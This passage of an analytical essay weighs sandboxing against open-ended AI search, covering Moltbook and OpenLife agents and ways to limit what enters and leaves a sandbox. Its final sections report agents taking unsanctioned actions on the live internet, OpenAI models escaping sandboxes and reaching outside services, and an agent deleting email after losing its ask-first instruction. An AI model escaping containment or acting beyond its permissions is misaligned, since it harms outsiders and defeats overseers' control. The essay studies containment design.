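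A correlation of 0.84 is high enough to be useful, but it still leaves many mistakes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the simulator puts about 82 per cent of pairs of results in the right order. It gets the rest wrong, mostly when the two results are close.

The correlation also comes from a model trained only on real data. A policy trained in the simulator might have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and its simulated score could then be a much poorer guide to its real performance. *X2Real Technical Report* warns of such exploitation and keeps its training scenes separate from its test scenes. This is a serious problem for an open-ended search, because repeatedly selecting candidates by their simulated scores will favour any that exploit the simulator's errors, and a correlation measured before the search may no longer hold afterwards.

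Some failures on transfer come from unfamiliar conditions rather than from the gap between simulation and reality. In simulation, the best policy on the benchmark succeeded at 53.9 per cent of tasks under familiar conditions and 34.3 per cent under unfamiliar ones. A robot that loses 20 percentage points when it leaves the simulator might therefore have lost them in another simulator too. More varied training would help with this, and a sealed system can provide that variety for itself.

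### Known rules and rules still to be discovered

How much an AI system can achieve without contact with the real world depends heavily on whether its designers already know the rules of the domain. Understanding AI contrasts chess with driving. A program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game, but one that drives a simulated car has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving a real car.

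| Domain | What designers can put into the simulator | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Go or formal proofs | All the rules | Nothing further |
| Sorting objects on a belt | The laws of motion, but not this robot's exact properties | Measurements and some demonstrations, mostly once |
| Driving in traffic | The laws of motion, but not what people will do | Records of real traffic, with new ones as habits and roads change |
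| Testing a new drug | Much of the chemistry, but not every effect on the body | Experiments on new candidates |

Self-driving cars show how simulation and real data depend on each other. Understanding AI reports that by 2021 Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo used the real miles to check and improve its simulator. The cars still had trouble with police officers directing traffic, because simulating an officer accurately means simulating a mind as well as a body. The Free Press Journal, citing Wikipedia, reports that in February 2026 Waymo adopted Genie 3, a learned world model, to build a driving simulator. Such a model can imitate officers in the recordings it was trained on, so it should help more with familiar gestures than with an officer who improvises.

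Some of what a simulator lacks is factual information that the laws of physics don't imply, such as how many troops a country has stationed on a particular coast, another of Understanding AI's examples. If anyone outside knows such facts, a planner can get them from a read-only feed without acting on the world.

Even known rules may not be enough in practice. Physicists have known the basic equation for the electrons in a molecule since 1926, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows so steeply with the number of electrons that chemists often find it quicker to make the molecule and measure it. A large enough sealed computer could in principle replace that experiment. No computer could replace real observations for the astronomer in the Newtonian simulator, because there the law itself is missing.

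Experiments are slow, so Ding and Wang expect the slowest necessary physical test to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If each of FunSearch's roughly one million iterations had required a day in a laboratory, its search for a packing rule would have taken about 2,700 years, or just under three years with 1,000 laboratories in parallel. Automated laboratories may shorten experiments, but Zhu and Cai conclude that these laboratories have so far proved feasible only within limits and have not been shown to run reliably without supervision.

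The practical compromise is to screen most candidates in a simulator and test only a few in real experiments. Some of those few must be candidates the simulator rates poorly, or the experiments will never show where it is too pessimistic.

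## Agents let loose on the open internet

Masumori and colleagues put the six OpenLife agents directly into the real world instead of checking a simulated world against it. They object that in the designed worlds of artificial life, researchers fix the possible states, the rules and the supply of resources in advance. Experiments in such worlds do not show whether anything life-like could sustain itself in the full complexity of human society.

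Nobody scripts the replies, obstacles and chance meetings that an agent encounters on the open internet. The agent can also change its surroundings, for example by publishing a website that people use. This is mainly an argument about autonomy, but it also matters for open-endedness, because if unforeseen problems keep arising, an agent that must solve them to survive might keep producing new things.

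### A language model with a memory and a budget

The language model in each OpenLife agent retains nothing from one session to the next, so other programs have to provide continuity. OpenLife builds on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that wakes an agent at intervals, connects it to messaging services and inserts text files about its identity into each session. The main additions work as follows:

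1. Perception programs turn messages, papers, wallet balances and other information into text that the model can read.
2. A memory program breaks the agent's experience into short statements and links them in a network. A language model judges from their meaning how closely two statements are related, so it can connect a submission with its later rejection even if the two notes share few words.
3. A review program describes in words how recent actions turned out. Lessons that recur go into a policy file. Masumori and colleagues avoid a numerical reward because it would impose a fixed objective.
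4. The agent can rewrite its own identity and policy files, which the next session then reads.
5. Every call to the model costs money. An agent that exhausts its budget counts as dead.

Early on, the system woke the first agent every five minutes, even overnight, so the agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its identity file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

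### Earning a living

The agents wrote about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord and produced about 70,000 turns of model output. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going once it ran out, so the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. On day 85, a stranger bought a short book of sami's essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance. This was the first money any agent had earned by itself.

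Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet. The model competently solved problems it was given but was much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. Websites also require phone numbers and use tests designed to exclude machines.

The sale was small but interesting, because the buyer decided independently of the model and of any simulator. A closed loop lacks this kind of outside signal. But one sale in twelve weeks gives an agent very little to learn from. Contact with the outside world also brings in bad information. For example, another agent, liv, ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it.

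### More initiative, and six distinct agents

Masumori and colleagues report two changes over the deployment that look like growing independence. The first is a rise in spontaneous messages, which they defined as those sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. They counted the rest as reactions, and at first nearly all messages were reactions.

In late April, the researchers changed the agents' standing instructions. The original instructions, inherited from OpenClaw, described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. The new ones described it as artificial life in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the new instructions plausibly caused much of this rise, but accept that they cannot separate this effect from anything that emerged by itself.

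Other research makes this explanation more likely. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites findings that the behaviour of similar agents depends mainly on their identity file and much less on social feedback. If so, the same edit might have had the same effect in a sealed world.

The 15-minute rule also makes the later figures hard to interpret. If messages arrive at random, 5 per cent will follow 15 minutes of silence at a rate of 12 an hour, compared with 61 per cent at two an hour. The agents wrote fewer messages after the allowance began, and the quieter channel could partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high.

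The second change is that the agents' outputs became easier to tell apart. The researchers turned each piece of self-directed output into a list of numbers representing its content. For each piece, let $a$ be its average distance from the same agent's other pieces, and $b$ its average distance from those of the most similar other agent. The silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In the agents' Discord conversations, it remained close to zero throughout because the agents all wrote in much the same way there.

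An agent can raise its score by repeating itself, so a high score does not mean that it is inventive. If $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.25. If repetition then lowers $a$ to 0.2, the score doubles to 0.5. Six agents that each got stuck on their own favourite subject would therefore appear to be developing individuality. The agents also ran on four different models, which could account for some of the differences. Comparing sami with uro would remove that problem, because both used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

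The agent Uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another agent, liv, made animations out of text characters, and the group designed a system for vouching for one another's identity. But Masumori and colleagues did not measure whether later works were still novel, or whether earlier ones helped an observer understand them.

Even a clear rise in novelty would have been hard to attribute to the internet. The researchers added sensors, tools and other programs throughout the run, often at the agents' request, and people repaired failures. The agents could find out about the experiment and sometimes discussed it. The researchers also did not run a matched group in a closed world. *TerraLingua* describes a sealed society, but its agents, rules and measures are too different for it to serve as a control. Masumori and colleagues defend changing the system during the run as part of their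 method, which is to build a system, see what it needs and then supply that. Their claim that researchers can now run and study such agents on the open internet is well supported, and they do not claim to have created artificial life.

### Who invented the lobster religion?

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, offers evidence on a far larger scale. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. They were soon debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and spreading a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. If the agents had invented all this by talking to one another, it would be strong evidence that an open network generates novelty.

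In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of the activity on Moltbook came from people. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it disrupts the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which suggested human influence.

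Li traced six viral phenomena to the agents that first posted about them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. Four of the phenomena showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's suggestions, and one was unclear. A security failure had also let people post directly as any agent.

The timing method is sensitive to interruptions. A perfectly regular agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.4. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study, so including that gap could make autonomous agents look human-influenced. The scores also did not correlate with the promotional language and other signs of human prompting that Li looked for in the posts. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the viral posts are poor evidence of invention by agents.

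The agents also did little to develop the ideas they received. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Features of the opening post also faded quickly. Their half-life was 0.58 levels of reply in threads that people had probably started and 0.72 in autonomous ones, so between 30 and 38 per cent of the original signal would remain after one level. Picbreeder's visitors, by contrast, kept breeding from one another's pictures for many generations.

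### Did Moltbook stay varied?

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether its agents converged. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined the forum's first weeks in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* The average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained very different from one another. New phrases kept appearing as old ones vanished, and clusters of similar posts did not become tighter. The agents also had little influence on each other. After an agent commented on a post, the agent's own posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

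These results are evidence against homogenisation, but they do not establish open-endedness, because a noisy television also keeps showing different pictures around a constant average. To demonstrate lasting novelty in Hughes and colleagues' sense, a study would have to show that later posts become harder to predict from what an observer knew at the start.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed the forum for nearly five months and collected 13.5 million posts and comments. They concentrated on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. If an agent writes $n$ items in a week, and $x_i$ is the list of numbers representing item $i$, scaled to length 1, their measure of its variety amounts to the average distance between pairs of items:

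$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\big).$$

A second measure, $D_{\text{peers}}$, compares each item with the most similar items by five other agents in the same week. Lai and colleagues calculated both for users of Reddit, a discussion site for people, as well:

| Measure | Moltbook agents | Reddit users | Weekly change for agents, first four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
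| Variety within one author's week | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.0130 (95% interval −0.0151 to −0.0108) |
| Distance from the nearest peers | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 (−0.0034 to −0.0014) |

For comparison, two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Neither measure declined among Reddit users. The fall in variety also appeared when the researchers compared older and younger agents within the same week, so it was not just a change in what everyone was discussing. Convergence between agents is less certain, because the same check gave a weaker result that chance could explain, and only 45 per cent of agents observed for at least four weeks moved closer to their peers.

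Most of the difference between agents and people was there from the beginning. An agent loses 0.013 a week, or about 0.05 in four weeks, while the gap between agents and Reddit users is 0.30. Some of that gap may come from the models' characteristic style or the agents' narrower range of topics.

The two studies of Moltbook are compatible, because each agent can become less varied as it ages while the forum as a whole stays varied, if enough newcomers arrive. The earlier study mainly covered the whole forum, and over a shorter period.

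About 12.7 per cent of agents ranked in the top fifth on both measures. Of the 365 in this group with at least four weeks of data, 294 showed no significant decline in rank. But an agent can keep its rank while its variety falls if the others decline too.

What owners gave their agents may partly explain why some agents' output was more varied than others'. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Nearly all had changed their agents' setup, whether or not the output was varied. But among owners who had made changes, 39 per cent of those with more varied agents had most recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. One interviewee advised, "Feed it something that is not about AI". Another widened his agent's subject from food prices to finance when its replies became repetitive.

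This evidence for live human input is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign owners to different practices at random, they made many comparisons among few survey respondents, and owners may have written some posts themselves. Connecting agents to a public network does not seem to have been enough to keep them varied. In communities with more novel agents, the other agents also wrote slightly more varied posts, though a shared source of new material could explain both.

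### Sealed conversations and other long runs

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a language model talk for 1,000 rounds with no outside contact and no set topic. They repeated this three times with each of five models. The agents kept using new words but stayed near their original subjects. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.192 away from its first ten rounds.

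A conversation can keep finding new subjects without getting further from its starting point, so Kong and colleagues also measured the breadth of meanings in equal amounts of text. Breadth fell by 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.038), a real but small narrowing.

None of the thirteen remedies reliably helped. Making one model choose its words much more randomly expanded its vocabulary 36-fold, but its average distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense. Injecting a brief disturbance from outside every 30 rounds also failed, which suggests that occasional disturbances are not enough, though this is weaker evidence about the effect of a world that responds to the agents continuously.

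In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days, with live New York weather, news and limited internet access. Only the models behind the agents differed between towns. All ten agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and governed themselves without recorded crimes, while those running Grok 4.1 Fast were all dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents survived but, despite having access to real news, developed elaborate stories that did not match the facts of their world.

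Akkil and colleagues counted posts, new tools and changes to each town's constitution, but these totals do not show whether novelty lasted. AI Village, which ran for months with humans involved only in the setup, is also hard to judge. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the agents built word games, launched a newsletter and sustained projects for several weeks, but they also kept falling into unproductive loops. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better, so some of the limitations probably came from the earlier models rather than their surroundings.

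### A fair comparison of open and closed groups

To test whether openness sustains novelty, an experimenter would have to run the same agents with and without it. Emergence World could host part of this test, because its operators can switch off the live feeds. Comparing two conditions would still leave it unclear whether the agents benefited from new information or from a world that responded to them. A third group can separate these effects:

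| Group | What comes in | Can the agents influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | A library collected before the start | No |
| Replay | A recording of everything an open group received, delivered on the same schedule | No |
| Open | Live web pages, messages and payments | Yes |

Comparing the sealed and replay groups would show the value of fresh information, while comparing the replay and open groups would show the value of getting a response. Some recorded replies would refer to posts that the replay agents had not written, so the experimenter should tell those agents that the replies were addressed to another group.

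Everything else would have to stay the same. The model, instructions and software could not change once the experiment began, and every agent would get the same allowance regardless of what it earned. People would make repairs according to written rules, and all the agents would receive the same information about the experiment.

The measure of novelty also needs care. An agent that reposted the day's headlines would seem endlessly inventive to an observer who had not seen the news. The observer should therefore read the incoming material too. Let $F_{1:T}$ be everything that reached the agents before they made artifact $X_T$. The surprise that remains is

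$$N(t,T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(X_T\mid X_{1:t},F_{1:T}\big)\big].$$

The tests for novelty and learnability can then use $N$ instead of the ordinary loss. People who do not know which group made each artifact could judge whether any of the artifacts are worth having.

Agents in one group influence each other, so six agents that talk together count as one observation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between groups, the experimenter would need about 17 groups in each condition. With six agents per group and $15 a day for each agent, twelve weeks would cost $7,560 per group, or about $390,000 for 51 groups across three conditions. Twelve weeks is probably a minimum, because early differences may disappear once every group has settled down.

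If the sealed groups level off while the replay and open groups continue, incoming information is what matters. If only the open groups continue, the agents need a world that responds to them. If all three level off together, the limit probably lies in the model or its memory, and more contact would do little to remove it.

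## Which sandboxes leave open-ended search viable

If the replay groups in such an experiment kept up with the open ones, a search could stay open-ended behind a barrier that lets information in and nothing out. The argument that sandboxing defeats itself overlooks this possibility. It assumes that open-endedness requires coupling to the outside world and that a sandbox removes all coupling. The endless row of switches shows that open-endedness is possible in principle without such coupling, though a search for products that people want may still require it. The second assumption is false because a sandbox can let information in while letting nothing out.

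A sandbox is meant to stop a system from affecting the outside world, but people run a search to use what it finds. If an engineer builds a bridge designed by a sealed program, that program has affected the world. A sandbox could prevent this only by hiding its results from everyone, which would leave no reason to run the search. A useful sandbox can therefore only limit what enters and put a person or a fixed rule between the system's output and the world. Whether open-ended search remains viable inside it depends on what passes in each direction.

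### What each grade lets through

| Grade of coupling | Lets in | Lets out | Discoveries that survive | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed world written by designers | Nothing after the start | What observers see | Consequences of known rules, such as proofs and game strategies | Observers may act on a harmful result |
| Sealed world containing frozen human data | Nothing new | What observers see | New combinations of recorded knowledge, and products that suit recorded tastes | The system can learn about people, software and sandboxes |
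| Refreshed read-only feed | New text, data or measurements | What observers see | Forecasts and other work that depends on current events | Strangers can plant misleading material, and the connection may leak |
| Exchange through human intermediaries | Choices and test results | Artifacts and requests that people review | New materials, medicines or jokes that need a real trial | People may approve something they do not understand |
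| Free action | Whatever comes back | Actions that nobody approves one by one | Discoveries that need fast or constant interaction, such as how to earn a living | The system may harm outsiders before anyone notices |

Each grade in the table allows all the discoveries that the grades above it allow. Adding a frozen library provides much of what people would want from the search, including a judge that approximates their tastes, without opening a new channel while the system runs. Moving from intermediaries to free action probably adds much less, mainly speed and the chance to live among people, and it removes the last check on what the system does.

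Zhu and Cai separate how directly an agent's actions affect its surroundings from what the agent may do without asking. The table combines the two. The surroundings range from simulations that anyone can reset, through live services with limits, to social and physical settings where damage is hard to undo. The agent's authority ranges from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions that a person approves, to making changes directly.

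An automated laboratory falls between the table's last two rows if it can run only procedures from an approved list, behind safety interlocks, without a person approving every step. Zhu and Cai suggest that such a system may be more trustworthy than an agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords, even if the agent's work seems less consequential. The richness of an environment is also a poor guide to its danger, since one short message to a real bank could do more harm than months of activity in a generated landscape.

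### Reading and acting

A strict sandbox can allow a great deal of reading, provided that people or fixed programs outside choose what to copy in. If the system misreads a copy of the day's newspapers, it forms a false belief but harms nobody outside, whereas a mistaken order sent to a pharmacy could hurt someone.

A system that can only read can score forecasts, but it can't test new designs, such as a flood barrier that nobody has built. Given records of thousands of past experiments, it could look up results for designs similar to ones already tried. But an open-ended search will tend to move away from those designs, because it has to keep producing new things.

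Reading also creates a risk that doesn't depend on open channels. From a large library, a system can learn how computer networks work, how people respond to flattery and that companies test AI systems in sandboxes, and it keeps this knowledge even if nothing new ever enters. Designers could reduce the risk by choosing the library to fit the task, for example by giving a chemistry search chemistry papers and no computing manuals. But a system that judges what people find interesting needs to know a lot about people, so the text that makes a search relevant to them also adds to the risk.

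One way around this is to separate the judge from the search. The search could run with a narrow library, while a frozen model trained on human culture judges its products and returns only a score from 1 to 10. Each score carries at most 3.3 bits, so the search would gain information about human taste slowly and gain little other information about people. The search would be slower, and it might also find products that exploit the judge's mistakes.

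### Twenty tests a day

Intermediaries can give a sealed search experimental results that it can't get by reading, but very little information gets in this way. Suppose the search produces 10,000 designs a day, and people outside build and test 20 of them and enter each result as a pass or a fail. Each result carries at most one bit, so at most 20 bits enter the sandbox each day. Over a year that is 7,300 bits, or about 900 bytes, the size of a 150-word note.

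The true figure will usually be lower, because a result carries a full bit only if passing and failing were equally likely. If one design in ten passes, the day's results carry about 9 bits, and if one in a hundred passes, they carry less than 2. Testing designs that are as likely to fail as to pass therefore gives the search the most information, but a customer would prefer tests of the designs most likely to work.

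A read-only feed of one megabyte a day supplies up to 8 million bits, 400,000 times as many as 20 pass-or-fail tests. But the feed may contain nothing about the search's own designs, whereas every test result concerns a design the search selected. Choosing tests lets the search narrow down an answer quickly. Suppose a new glue holds only if it cures above a certain temperature, and the oven has $2^{20}$, or about a million, temperature settings. If the search can wait for each result before ordering the next test, it can try the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat. It then finds the threshold in 20 tests, which is one day's allowance. If the laboratory runs each day's 20 tests at the same time, they divide the remaining range into 21 parts, and the search needs five days.

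Now suppose the system can only read about tests that other people ran at random settings, again 20 a day. After a year it has 7,300 results, and about 290 settings are still possible on average. Five days of choosing its own tests narrows down the settings more than a year of reading about other people's, although both provide the same kind of result at the same rate.

The glue example is unusually favourable because the tests are perfectly reliable and each one rules out a whole range of settings. In a domain like Hash Chemistry, where one result reveals nothing about the next design, 20 tests would settle only 20 of 10,000 designs. The feed is far better for some questions, such as next year's prices, which no number of glue tests will reveal. A search can use both tests and the feed, because a properly isolated feed adds nothing to what leaves the sandbox.

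Some of the 20 daily tests should go to designs that the search has rejected, to catch errors in its internal simulator. If 1 in 100 rejections is a mistake, testers who use 5 tests a day on randomly chosen rejects will find a mistake about once every 20 days.

Far more information leaves this sandbox than enters it. If each design is a one-megabyte file, 20 designs a day can carry 160 million bits, which is too much for anyone to check thoroughly. The sandbox's designers could instead limit the search to a catalogue of 1,000 known recipes. Choosing 20 a day would then convey only about 138 bits, but the testers would get through the entire catalogue in 50 days, and the search would have nothing left to propose.

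A better compromise is to approve 1,000 components and require each design to combine ten of them in a chosen order. This allows $10^{30}$ designs, far more than anyone could test, yet 20 designs carry only about 2,000 bits. Approved components can still combine into something dangerous, so people have to review the designs, but they can read all 20 in a day. A tight limit on output can therefore leave an open-ended search viable, as long as the permitted components can combine in enough ways.

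### Control, creativity and ignorance

Ecoffet and colleagues explain the tension between control and creativity by imagining two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, which helps discovery but may also spread new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell one another, which may greatly slow progress. Like whoever makes the rules for such a society, the designer of an open-ended search chooses the incentives and conditions but not the products.

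The agents that emerge may also develop aims that differ from the incentives that shaped them. Evolution favoured people who had children, but people invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that art, justice and much else that people value exist because people stopped pursuing reproduction alone, so a designer might want agents to outgrow their original incentives too. This makes it hard to keep an open-ended search safe just by specifying its goals more carefully.

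A sandbox can give its designers some of the benefits of both societies. Inside, agents can share everything and follow their interests, while people control what leaves. It also eases a problem that Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, which is finding good candidates without ever trying a catastrophic one. A simulated robot can fall downstairs a thousand times without harm, so designers need to guard against catastrophe only when they test the few candidates that leave the sandbox.

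Ecoffet and colleagues propose research projects to study the problem. One would search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. Another would rehearse the move to reality by training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. They make few confident recommendations, and the evidence they had in 2020 did not settle whether designers can have both control and creativity.

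Sheth and colleagues argue that safety research must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents, because no single inspection can clear a system whose products keep changing. They define the risk of a future artifact as the harm that an observer expects from it:

$$R_t(X_T)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(X_T)\mid M_t\big].$$

Here $h(X_T)$ is the harm that artifact $X_T$ would do, and $M_t$ is the observer's model at time $t$. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is at most $\varepsilon$. Even if everything a system has made so far passes this test, something it makes next year may fail. An agent can also lose its safeguards as it runs. Sheth and colleagues describe one that began deleting its user's email after its memory program discarded an instruction to ask before acting.

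Novelty adds to the difficulty because an open-ended system always produces some later artifact that is harder to predict. But an unpredictable artifact isn't necessarily harmful, and a search for melodies could keep surprising listeners without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that designers can allow more freedom in art and games than in science or robotics, where failures can be severe.

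They also claim that a designer who improves any two of speed, novelty and safety must give up some of the third. This is plausible when the capacity for checking is fixed. If reviewers can properly examine 20 designs a day, sending them 40 halves the time they have for each. The claim is less convincing as a general law, because a sealed search for new board games can be fast and inventive with little danger, and better tools for checking could improve all three.

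One proposed measure is a budget that limits how much complexity or novelty each new artifact may add. This would give reviewers time to learn, which should help keep the series learnable for them. The system could still move far from its starting point, because small steps compound. A design that becomes 1 per cent more complex each day is almost 38 times as complex after a year.

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022; also known as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*) mainly restricts what the agents know. It proposes raising societies of agents in "simboxes", simulated worlds without modern technology, usually with magic in its place. The agents would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Human judges would watch from outside and rate how well the agents served one another's interests. The agents would never see the ratings,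 so they could not learn to please the judges.

Cannell would also let little out of a simbox. If an agent's likely benefits were small compared with its danger, he would release a few bits at most, such as its score. Only an agent with a much better balance of benefit and risk could move to our world. He thinks religion is a bigger problem than escape, because agents that believed in divine judgement would have a reason to behave well whatever their values, so the test would reveal little about those values.

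Cannell admits that ignorance limits ability. If John von Neumann had grown up in a village in about 400 BCE, he writes, von Neumann might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably a farmer. A search inside a simbox could still be open-ended, and people might enjoy following its history. But its agents would not invent a medicine for us, because they would know nothing about our bodies. The simbox would be useful for learning which kinds of agent treat others well.

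Even that knowledge might not transfer, because an agent that is kind while it knows only a village may behave differently after it has read the internet. Similarly, an artifact can pass Sheth and colleagues' test now and a later one can fail it. The proposal also fits poorly with agents built on today's language models, which have already been trained on text about computers and simulations. Cannell's simplest version is a text adventure run by a language model, which might reveal facts about our world. Developers who wanted agents without this knowledge would have to train them from scratch and keep human text away from them.

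### What live access cost in 2026

Letting agents act freely has the opposite drawback, because they know a great deal and can act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in late July, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

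AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off filters that normally prevent misuse. Its figures do not estimate how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, particularly because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI does not know whether the agents understood that their targets were real. It now requires a reason for connecting any evaluation to the internet. For this evaluation, a stored collection of tools might have been enough without internet access.

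The connection also let runs that should have been independent influence one another, because one agent left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. Anyone comparing open and sealed groups of agents would have to guard against this, or one group's discoveries could spread to the others.

In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox that should have had no internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing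 power as the work it monitored. At that rate, a search that used all its computing power to run and monitor models could take about 83 per cent as many steps as it could without monitoring.

A second breach followed on 20 September. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a person using only a stored collection of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the agent could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

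This agent and some of those at AISI had tasks that were hard or seemingly impossible to complete by permitted means. AISI had worded some of its instructions wrongly, so some tasks looked unsolvable within the rules. It suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, although some agents did so even with the right instructions. AISI is adding checks that its tasks have a legitimate solution. An open-ended search can't rely on such checks, because it keeps inventing tasks at the edge of what its agents can do, and nobody knows in advance which ones have solutions. Its sandbox therefore has to contain the agents even when their task is impossible.

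OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that its agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

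On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) describes the change as a safety measure that followed a series of incidents.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep live access if its models needed it, so the decision is some evidence that advanced training can work without it. It is weaker evidence about open-ended search, because each model needs to improve only until its training ends, and the company can collect new pages and learn from its customers before it trains the next one. A sealed search that ran for years on the same stored data would get no new information from outside.

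Many of the weaknesses OpenAI found were in connections it had kept for routine purposes. The channel for 20 tests a day could work without a network connection. Someone could type in the results each evening, and a day's designs, each a list of ten component numbers, would fit on one printed page. People would still have to review the page before building anything, and they could make mistakes, but the search could not send anything out during the review.
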